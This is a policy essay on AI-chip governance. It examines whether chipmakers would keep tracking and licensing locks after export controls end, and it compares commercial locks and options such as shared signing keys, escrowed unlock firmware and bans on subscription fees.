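A control can also help a chipmaker sell more. *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Aarne, Fist and Withers, proposed "advance export market commitments", in which the government would promise to let companies sell chips with approved security features in certain markets. Without a promise in advance, a company might spend years developing the features and then find that officials still refused to approve its exports.

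The bill's supporters similarly argue that without a way to find smuggled chips, the government has to either block sales to whole regions or accept that some chips will reach China. Blocking sales pushes friendly countries toward other suppliers, and letting chips reach China defeats the controls. If officials could check where chips were, they could approve more sales.

New export rules made this trade more attractive in November 2026. Companies now need a license to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security considers diversion unusually likely. Martin interviewed Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that sells Nvidia hardware and has a base in Malaysia. Rudometkin complained that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely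 new layer of compliance". But he said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helped it get approval.

Rudometkin's response is the clearest sign so far that a business would accept tracking in exchange for market access. It is only one person's view, and the Commerce Department has not promised to approve anyone for using the tool. Still, the amounts at stake favor the trade. The smuggling estimate implies that an AI chip is worth at least $36,000. If Nvidia charged $50 a year, an invented fee, for each of 100,000 GPUs in Fleet Intelligence, it would collect $5 million. It would take in the same amount by selling about 140 more chips. (A chip costs much more to supply than a software service, so the comparison in profit would be less lopsided.)

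Income from market access would end with the export limits, but chipmakers could keep collecting a subscription fee as long as customers were willing or obliged to pay it. The political benefits of tracking would also fade with the limits. Nvidia may hope that a reporting tool will persuade Congress not to pass Foster's licensing bill, but it would have that reason to offer the tool only while Congress wants to control chips.

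| What the hook brings the chipmaker | What happens when export limits end |
|---|---|
| Approval for sales to restricted countries | The maker no longer needs the hook for these sales |
| Less pressure for stricter laws | The pressure has mostly gone |
| Customers who like the monitoring tools | They can keep using them |
| Fees for tracking | They could continue, but Nvidia charges none so far |
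| Distrust among foreign buyers | It continues, and the maker can't blame the law |
| Bills for landmark servers | They continue until the maker shuts the servers down |

A chipmaker can't be sure that export limits have ended for good. In 2025 the Trump administration loosened the rules for some Nvidia chips. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer that location checks made sense only while the government cared about restricting China's access, a concern that "may not exist for much longer". A little over a year later, the same administration had tightened the rules on five countries and senators of both parties were demanding to know how chips had reached China, so a company that had removed its tracking in 2025 would have regretted it.

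That gives chipmakers a reason unrelated to fees to keep remote control, since they may want it available in case the rules return. The reason is stronger for chips that customers already own than for new ones. Nvidia could put tracking software back into future chips within months, but owners would have little reason to install it on the chips they had.

Some politicians may not want oversight to end. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, asks whether the country could trust American companies with its most sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight". If Congress decided that oversight should be permanent, chipmakers would keep the remote controls because the law required them, and their commercial motives would hardly matter.

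### Whether anyone charges for a governance function

No chipmaker is known to have charged customers for a function it built for governance. Fleet Intelligence, the most obvious candidate for such a charge, is free. This is only weak evidence against the persistence argument's second premise, that makers find ways to charge for what they have installed, because the tool is only a year old and Nvidia made it compulsory for some customers only in November 2026.

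Nvidia has given software away and later charged for it, as it did with AI Enterprise on its DGX servers. It could do the same with Fleet Intelligence, keeping the location check free and charging for more useful features, such as warnings about which GPUs are about to fail. Large operators might pay for those warnings because a failed chip can interrupt an expensive training run.

Charging for the location check itself would be harder to defend. Neoclouds outside the United States must use it, so they would probably have to pay Nvidia to enforce a rule on them. A fee would also give Nvidia a financial interest in the rule, which might make Congress less willing to trust Nvidia's advice on how strict the rule should be. A small fee of $50 a year per GPU would raise $5 million a year from 100,000 GPUs, which might not pay for a full network of landmark servers, since that could cost up to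 $12.5 million a year.

Nvidia could profit from location data without charging for it. For example, it might sell chips more cheaply in poorer countries and use the data to catch dealers who resold them in richer ones. The data alone would not stop the resale, but Nvidia could refuse to honor the warranty or to sell those dealers any more chips. HP did something similar when it refused warranty repairs based on its printers' records of which cartridges people had used. There is no sign that Nvidia has used location data this way or plans to.

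If Nvidia kept Fleet Intelligence after export limits ended, the government could do less with it than the persistence argument suggests. It could ask Nvidia for records of where chips were, and those from honest customers might be useful, but it could not use the tool to stop a training run. Smugglers would have a strong reason to disconnect their chips, and without a law requiring reports, a missing report would not prove wrongdoing.

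Foster's planned licensing bill would leave chipmakers with much more control over the chips they sell. A GPU that had to verify a license before it could connect would contain a way to withhold computing from its owner, and customers already pay for computing by the hour. Nvidia has run license servers for virtual GPUs for more than a decade, so it would also know how to bill for it.

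## When a maker keeps a lock and when it drops it

If Congress passed Foster's licensing bill and repealed it years later, chipmakers would have to decide whether to keep the licensing system they had built. The commercial cases give some idea of what would influence their decision.

### The cases side by side

The table leaves out Fleet Intelligence, which reports on chips but does not lock them. Makers rarely publish how much money a lock makes, so most of the revenue entries are estimates.

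| Lock | Lock-dependent revenue | Buyers' bargaining power | Rivals | Where the lock sits | Key holder | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM mainframe capacity | Unknown, probably large | Weak, because leaving takes years | Two at first, few now | Firmware | IBM | Kept since 1999 |
| Intel On Demand | Apparently small | Strong, especially for cloud companies | AMD | Inside the processor | Intel, and probably server makers for licenses | Dropped from new chips |
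| Nvidia virtual GPUs | Unknown, at least some | Moderate, because many can use whole GPUs instead | AMD, but CUDA programs are hard to move | Driver and license server | Nvidia | Kept since 2015 |
| Nvidia mining limiter | Little or none | Miners could get around it | AMD | Driver and firmware | Nvidia | Removed in 2022 |
| BMW heated seats | Small | Strong | Many carmakers | Car software and BMW's servers | BMW | Fee dropped, system kept |
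| Tesla Full Self-Driving | Probably hundreds of millions of dollars a year | Moderate, because the car drives without it | Other carmakers' driver assistance | Car software and Tesla's servers | Tesla | Kept, now by subscription only |
| HP cartridges | Unknown, but 1% of supplies revenue is $109 million | Weak once they own the printer | Most have similar locks | Printer firmware | HP | Kept for ten years |

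Neither the maker's control of the lock nor the lock's strength explains why some locks lasted. The maker had control in every case, and Intel dropped a lock built into its processors while Nvidia has kept one that relies largely on drivers. A government that hoped to reuse a commercial lock could not count on makers keeping the strongest ones.

The locks that lasted mostly bring in recurring revenue, often from customers already committed to the product. A bank runs short of mainframe capacity years after writing its programs for the machine, and a family runs out of ink after buying the printer. Intel, by contrast, was selling to companies that could compare processors before choosing one. TechRadar's *Widely panned is an understatement* reported that cloud buyers refused to pay fees for functions their processors already contained, which is more direct evidence of their bargaining power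 than their absence from Intel's list of providers.

Seven well-known cases can't show how much each factor matters. Customers with little bargaining power also tend to bring in the most revenue, so it is hard to tell whether makers keep a lock because of the revenue or because customers can't push back. The cases also leave out locks that never made the news.

### A test for keeping a lock

A maker that wants the highest profit will keep a lock as long as, in a typical year,

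lock-dependent revenue + other benefits > upkeep + profit on lost sales + legal cost

Other benefits include better security, information about customers, and permission to sell in restricted markets. Upkeep is the cost of running the lock, and legal cost covers lawyers, settlements and fines. The test is little more than a definition of profit-seeking, but it shows which amounts would change if a government withdrew a rule.

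Here is an invented example, in which only the fee is realistic, since it matches the list price of Nvidia's AI Enterprise. A chipmaker's customers own 100,000 chips with a locked function. The owners of 20% of the chips pay $4,500 a year to use it, and would pay nothing if the lock were gone. There are no other benefits and no legal costs. The lock brings in

20,000 × $4,500 = $90 million

a year. Upkeep takes $10 million, which leaves $80 million. If the maker loses $30,000 in profit each time the lock drives away a sale, it can afford to lose

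$80 million ÷ $30,000 ≈ 2,667

sales a year before the lock costs more than it earns. The result depends heavily on how many owners pay.

| Share of chips whose owners pay | Revenue a year | Lost sales at which the lock stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $90 million | About 2,667 |
| 10% | $45 million | About 1,167 |
| 5% | $22.5 million | About 417 |
| 0.5% | $2.25 million | The lock never pays |

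If the lock loses the maker no sales, it breaks even when owners pay for about 2.2% of the chips. At 0.5%, the revenue doesn't cover upkeep, so the maker should drop the lock even if no buyer objects to it.

One lost sale cancels the yearly fees from nearly seven chips. AI chip customers also buy thousands at a time, so one cloud company moving a 3,000-chip order to AMD would turn even the 20% case into a loss. A chipmaker would therefore have to worry more about a few large buyers, as Intel did, than about thousands of annoyed individuals, as HP does. Nvidia can resist that pressure while its chips are scarce and customers depend on CUDA, but a lock that makes money under those conditions might not after they change.

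Permission to sell abroad can outweigh everything else in the test. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that adoption limits chip-based governance more than technology does, and that chipmakers would gain wider market access by building in verification. Suppose the lock in the 0.5% case also lets the maker sell 5,000 chips a year that export rules would otherwise block. Those sales bring in 5,000 × $30,000 = $150 million in profit, so the maker pays the $10 million for upkeep. If the government lifts the export rules, the maker can sell those chips without the lock. The lock then brings in only $2.25 million in fees, which doesn't cover the upkeep, so the maker has a good reason to drop it.

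The test works differently for chips that customers already own. Removing the lock from them would take engineering work and might bring demands for refunds, but it would not win back buyers who had chosen another maker. If the licenses are permanent, the maker can instead stop selling them and leave the lock in place, at almost no cost. Intel seems to have done this with On Demand. A maker that issues recurring licenses, as Nvidia does, can't end its licensing so easily.

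### What can outlast a policy

An expired chip policy could leave behind a root of trust in the chips, a licensing service that issues and records licenses, and the authority to restrict who uses the chips. Profit affects each differently.

Chipmakers want the root of trust whether or not anyone pays for licenses. They need it to stop attackers from installing altered firmware and to deliver updates safely for years after a sale. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act expects makers to deal with security flaws for at least five years in most cases, and longer for hardware such as microprocessors. In the invented example, the chipmaker would keep the root of trust whether 20% of owners paid or none did, so license income would add little to the chance of that.

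The licensing service depends much more on income. It needs servers, staff, and records of which chip belongs to whom, and a maker can save money by closing it. But it is the easiest part to rebuild. Petrie estimated in 2024 that engineers could develop a fairly robust firmware version of offline licensing in six months. Getting owners to install it would probably be harder. He suggested that governments order owners to install it, or that those who refuse lose their warranty or their easier path to export approval for future chips.

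New hardware takes far longer. Aarne, Fist and Withers expected development to take 18 months to four years, and the new chips would then take another four years to become widespread, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. A government that might want controls again would therefore gain more from keeping the right hardware in new chips than from keeping the licensing service running. If it did want the service, it could pay the $10 million in the example, which comes to $100 per chip per year, a small amount beside the price of an AI chip. The service would then not depend on the maker finding enough paying customers.

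The authority to restrict use comes from laws and contracts. *Resourced Authority* places it in the signing key, which does determine what a chip will accept. But a company that holds the key may have no right to refuse a license to a customer who has paid. After a repeal, the company could refuse for public reasons only if its contract allowed this, as Tesla's Cybercab contract does for some resales. The government would need a new law or order to make the company refuse. Petrie and colleagues suggest that countries put legal, and perhaps constitutional, limits on the rules that governments may enforce through chips. With such limits in place, a later government could be barred from using the controls even if they still worked.

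### Whether a surviving lock would be strong enough

A commercial lock only has to make cheating more expensive than paying. In the example, a customer who broke the lock would save $4,500 a year, or $22,500 over five years, but would risk a lawsuit. A governance lock has to resist people to whom using the chips is worth much more than that. Petrie designed his 2025 off-switch mainly to stop a secret, non-state project with around $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. Such a project could spend $100,000 per chip if it put its whole budget into unlocking 10,000 of them.

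Some researchers want a standard that no existing lock meets. *Memo* (2024), an early proposal to put AI chips in tamper-proof cases, requires that even sophisticated physical tampering be unable to bypass the check without permanently disabling the chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a later study of the same approach, concludes that national governments can probably defeat today's best protective cases, though it could not estimate the cost per device. If equipment built to resist attack fails that standard, a lock built to collect fees will too.

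*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues for a lower standard, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of nuclear sites. It would be enough for tampering with a chip to leave evidence, even if the tampering succeeded. A commercial lock might meet this standard if strengthened somewhat, but someone would still have to look for the evidence. A chipmaker that kept its lock for the income would have no reason to send inspectors to data centers whose owners were paying on time.

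The same paper compares three ways to meter use and rates the counters already in GPUs as the weakest against a determined opponent. Engineers designed these counters to help find faults, and anyone can reach them through the firmware's ordinary interfaces. They may still be good enough to bill a cooperative customer.

Commercial demand could still improve the physical protection of AI chips. *Technical Options* expects companies to develop tamper resistance to protect their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, from theft. A chip that protects weights can respond to tampering by erasing its data and secret keys, but one that enforces a government's rules has to disable itself permanently, because otherwise the attacker could keep using it without the rules. *Technical Options* describes several ways to do this, including capacitors that burn out critical circuits. Few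 buyers would pay extra for a chip that destroys itself, so even a strong market for secure chips might not produce this kind.

The wrong party would probably also control the lock. In the commercial cases, the seller decides who gets a license and wants to give one to anybody who pays, so a smuggler with a shell company and a credit card could look like a good customer. A regulator would need staff to check applicants' identities and the power to reject them. It could take over the seller's records and servers, but it would have to build most of the checking itself.

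### Separate keys and separate updates

Petrie's 2024 design already gives the regulator its own key for signing licenses. He also wants auditors and security researchers with no ties to chipmakers to test the design, because makers may prioritize low costs and avoiding disruption to customers.

The main objection is that the maker signs the firmware, so it could still replace the regulator's key with its own. Petrie's 2025 design prevents this but creates a new danger. If every copy of the private key that signs licenses were lost or destroyed, nobody could issue licenses and the chips would stop working permanently. He suggests keeping encrypted backups in several places. Those backups would still need to be maintained if the agency responsible for them closed after its mandate ended.

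Separating security updates from other updates would help too. If a chipmaker released one update that both fixed a serious security flaw and turned the government's license into a paid one, owners would have to choose between paying and leaving their chips open to attack. Annex I of the Cyber Resilience Act, as reproduced in Prighter's *Annex I*, requires makers to provide security updates separately from updates that change what a product does, "where technically feasible". Security updates must also be free, unless a business customer has agreed otherwise for a tailor-made product, according to Danish Standards' *Essential cybersecurity requirements and definitions* (2025).

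The EU wrote these rules for security, not to control what makers may charge for. They would let an owner install the security fix without buying the license. But if the old firmware still required government licenses and nobody was issuing them, the chip wouldn't work even with the fix installed.

### A ban on charging

A more direct measure would forbid makers to use any function they had installed for governance to charge customers. Nobody prominent in AI governance seems to have proposed this, but New York has adopted a similar rule for cars. Padeanu's *New York Bans Car Subscriptions For Features Your Car Already Has* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law against subscriptions for some built-in features on November 23, 2026. She had vetoed an earlier bill on December 5, 2025, according to Plural Policy's *S 5708* (2025).

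The new law covers features that use hardware already in the car when it was sold and that keep working without further spending or support by the maker or anyone else. Heated seats meet both conditions. The law exempts connected services and driver assistance, so it does not affect Tesla's most profitable subscription. SlashGear's *Lawmakers Are Putting Their Foot Down About Subscription Car Features* (2025) reported that the earlier bill had singled out hands-free driving systems from Ford and General Motors as well as heated seats.

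The main objection is that makers can design around a ban. The Auto Wire's *New York moves to limit in-car subscription fees* criticized the exemptions in the earlier bill for this reason, and a chipmaker would have several ways to do it under a copy of New York's law:

- It could argue that a locked function needs continuing support because someone has to run the license server. A better rule would ask whether the function would need support if the license check were gone.
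- It could charge once. New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S9348A* (2026) defines a subscription as a service with recurring payments, so a single fee to unlock the same hardware remains legal.
- It could pay the fines. The maximum is $250 per sale for each violation. In the invented example, fines on 20,000 chips would come to $5 million, a small part of the $90 million in annual fees.

A broad ban could also hurt some buyers because, as McAfee's theory shows, a seller may use a lock to offer a cheaper version to people who would otherwise buy nothing. A narrow ban would avoid most of this harm by covering only functions that the law required the maker to install. Regulators would have to decide which functions those were, and a chipmaker could say that its license check was there for security.

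Morgan Lewis' *Navigating the Right to Repair Landscape in 2026* (2026), a law firm's advice to manufacturers on American repair and competition law, warns that security reasons for restricting customers must be legitimate, documented and narrow, or others may treat them as a pretext. Signed firmware would pass that test easily. A yearly fee for passing the firmware's checks would be harder to justify on security grounds, because an attacker could pay it too.

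### Shared control of the keys

Several organizations could share control, so that no single key holder has to be trusted. *Technical Options* describes a procedure in which each chip stores the public keys of *n* authorized signers. When new firmware arrives, the chip calculates a fingerprint of it and checks each signature against that fingerprint. The chip ignores unauthorized signers and counts each authorized signer only once. It installs the firmware only if at least *k* of the *n* signers have approved it.

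Suppose the signers were the chipmaker, two governments, a customers' association and an independent auditor, and three of the five had to agree. The chipmaker could not turn the government's license into a subscription without persuading at least two others. *Technical Options* would also allow different thresholds for different changes. A security fix might need only two signatures, while replacing the key that approves licenses might need four.

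The main objection is that shared control lets some signers threaten to disable the others' chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines this problem for a system in which major countries must all sign new rules. Each set of rules expires after a period such as three months, so that owners can't keep using old ones. If the countries disagree about the next set, every chip could lock down. A country that had secretly found a way to free its own chips could refuse to sign and leave everyone else's disabled.

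*International Security Applications* therefore proposes letting a smaller share of the signers extend the current rules. But if one signature were enough, a country could secretly extend the old rules for its own data centers after agreeing to stricter ones. If a majority of three signers were needed, two could make demands of the third.

The danger might be greater after a policy lost public support. Signers could close the offices that handled the keys, and chips would stop because nobody had sent an extension. A permanent right to fall back on a minimal rule set would let chips keep running small computing jobs. The same paper compares this guarantee to a bill of rights, but says it would be very hard to build into early versions.

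For licenses to operate a chip, as opposed to new rules, the paper suggests accepting a signature from any one of several major countries. A chip would then stop only if all of them refused to sign. This protects owners from a single hostile government, but it also lets a smuggler seek a license from any of those countries.

### A duty to unlock

A law could require makers to remove the license check when the mandate ended. No one prominent seems to be proposing this for AI chips either, though some proposals come close. *International Security Applications* describes a "ratchet" under which rules may only become looser, and says designers could get much the same effect by letting owners refuse updates. The Cyber Resilience Act suggests that makers "consider releasing the source code" of products they no longer support. But source code alone would not unlock a chip, because the root of trust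 would still reject firmware without the maker's signature.

Repair law goes further for some products. Washington State requires wheelchair makers to supply firmware as well as parts, according to iFixit's *Double Trouble for Repair Monopolies*. In *Unlocking the Right to Repair*, Faegre Drinker expects more states to ban parts pairing, which would force makers to reconsider their software locks. iFixit's *Colorado Adds Electronics to Right to Repair Protections* reports that Colorado's law also covers business equipment. But a right to repair a machine doesn't usually include a right to functions the owner never bought, and none of these laws requires a maker to unlock a product because a public policy has ended.

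Unlocking would also take some planning. Under Petrie's 2024 design, a regulator couldn't unlock a chip by issuing a final license with an enormous allowance, because the chip loses any unused allowance when it is switched off. The chip would need new firmware, and only the maker could sign it. If the maker had gone bankrupt or wanted to start charging, owners would have no other way to unlock their chips.

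A government could avoid this by having the maker sign the unlocking firmware in advance and leave it with an escrow agent, an independent party that would release it on an agreed date. The maker would have to deposit a new copy with each firmware release, because the counter that blocks old firmware would reject an outdated one. The agent would also have to guard the copies, since a thief who published one could unlock every chip while the mandate was still in force.

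Petrie's 2025 design would let a government unlock chips in stages. He recommends using different keys for different batches to limit the damage if someone steals a key. The government could publish the private keys one at a time, freeing older chips, which matter less for training the most advanced models, while keeping control of newer ones.

The main objection to a duty to unlock is that the government might need the control again. *Technical Options* raises a related problem with any permanent promise to owners. If a chip must always accept a minimal version of the firmware, and someone finds a security flaw in that version, nobody can fix the flaw without the owners' cooperation.

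Even after unlocking the chips, the government would still have a way to restore control. The root of trust would remain, so engineers could write a new license check in roughly the six months that Petrie estimated. The maker could also use the root of trust to add a new paid lock just as quickly, so a duty to unlock would work better alongside a ban on charging. In either case, owners who had grown used to unrestricted chips would have good reason to refuse the update.
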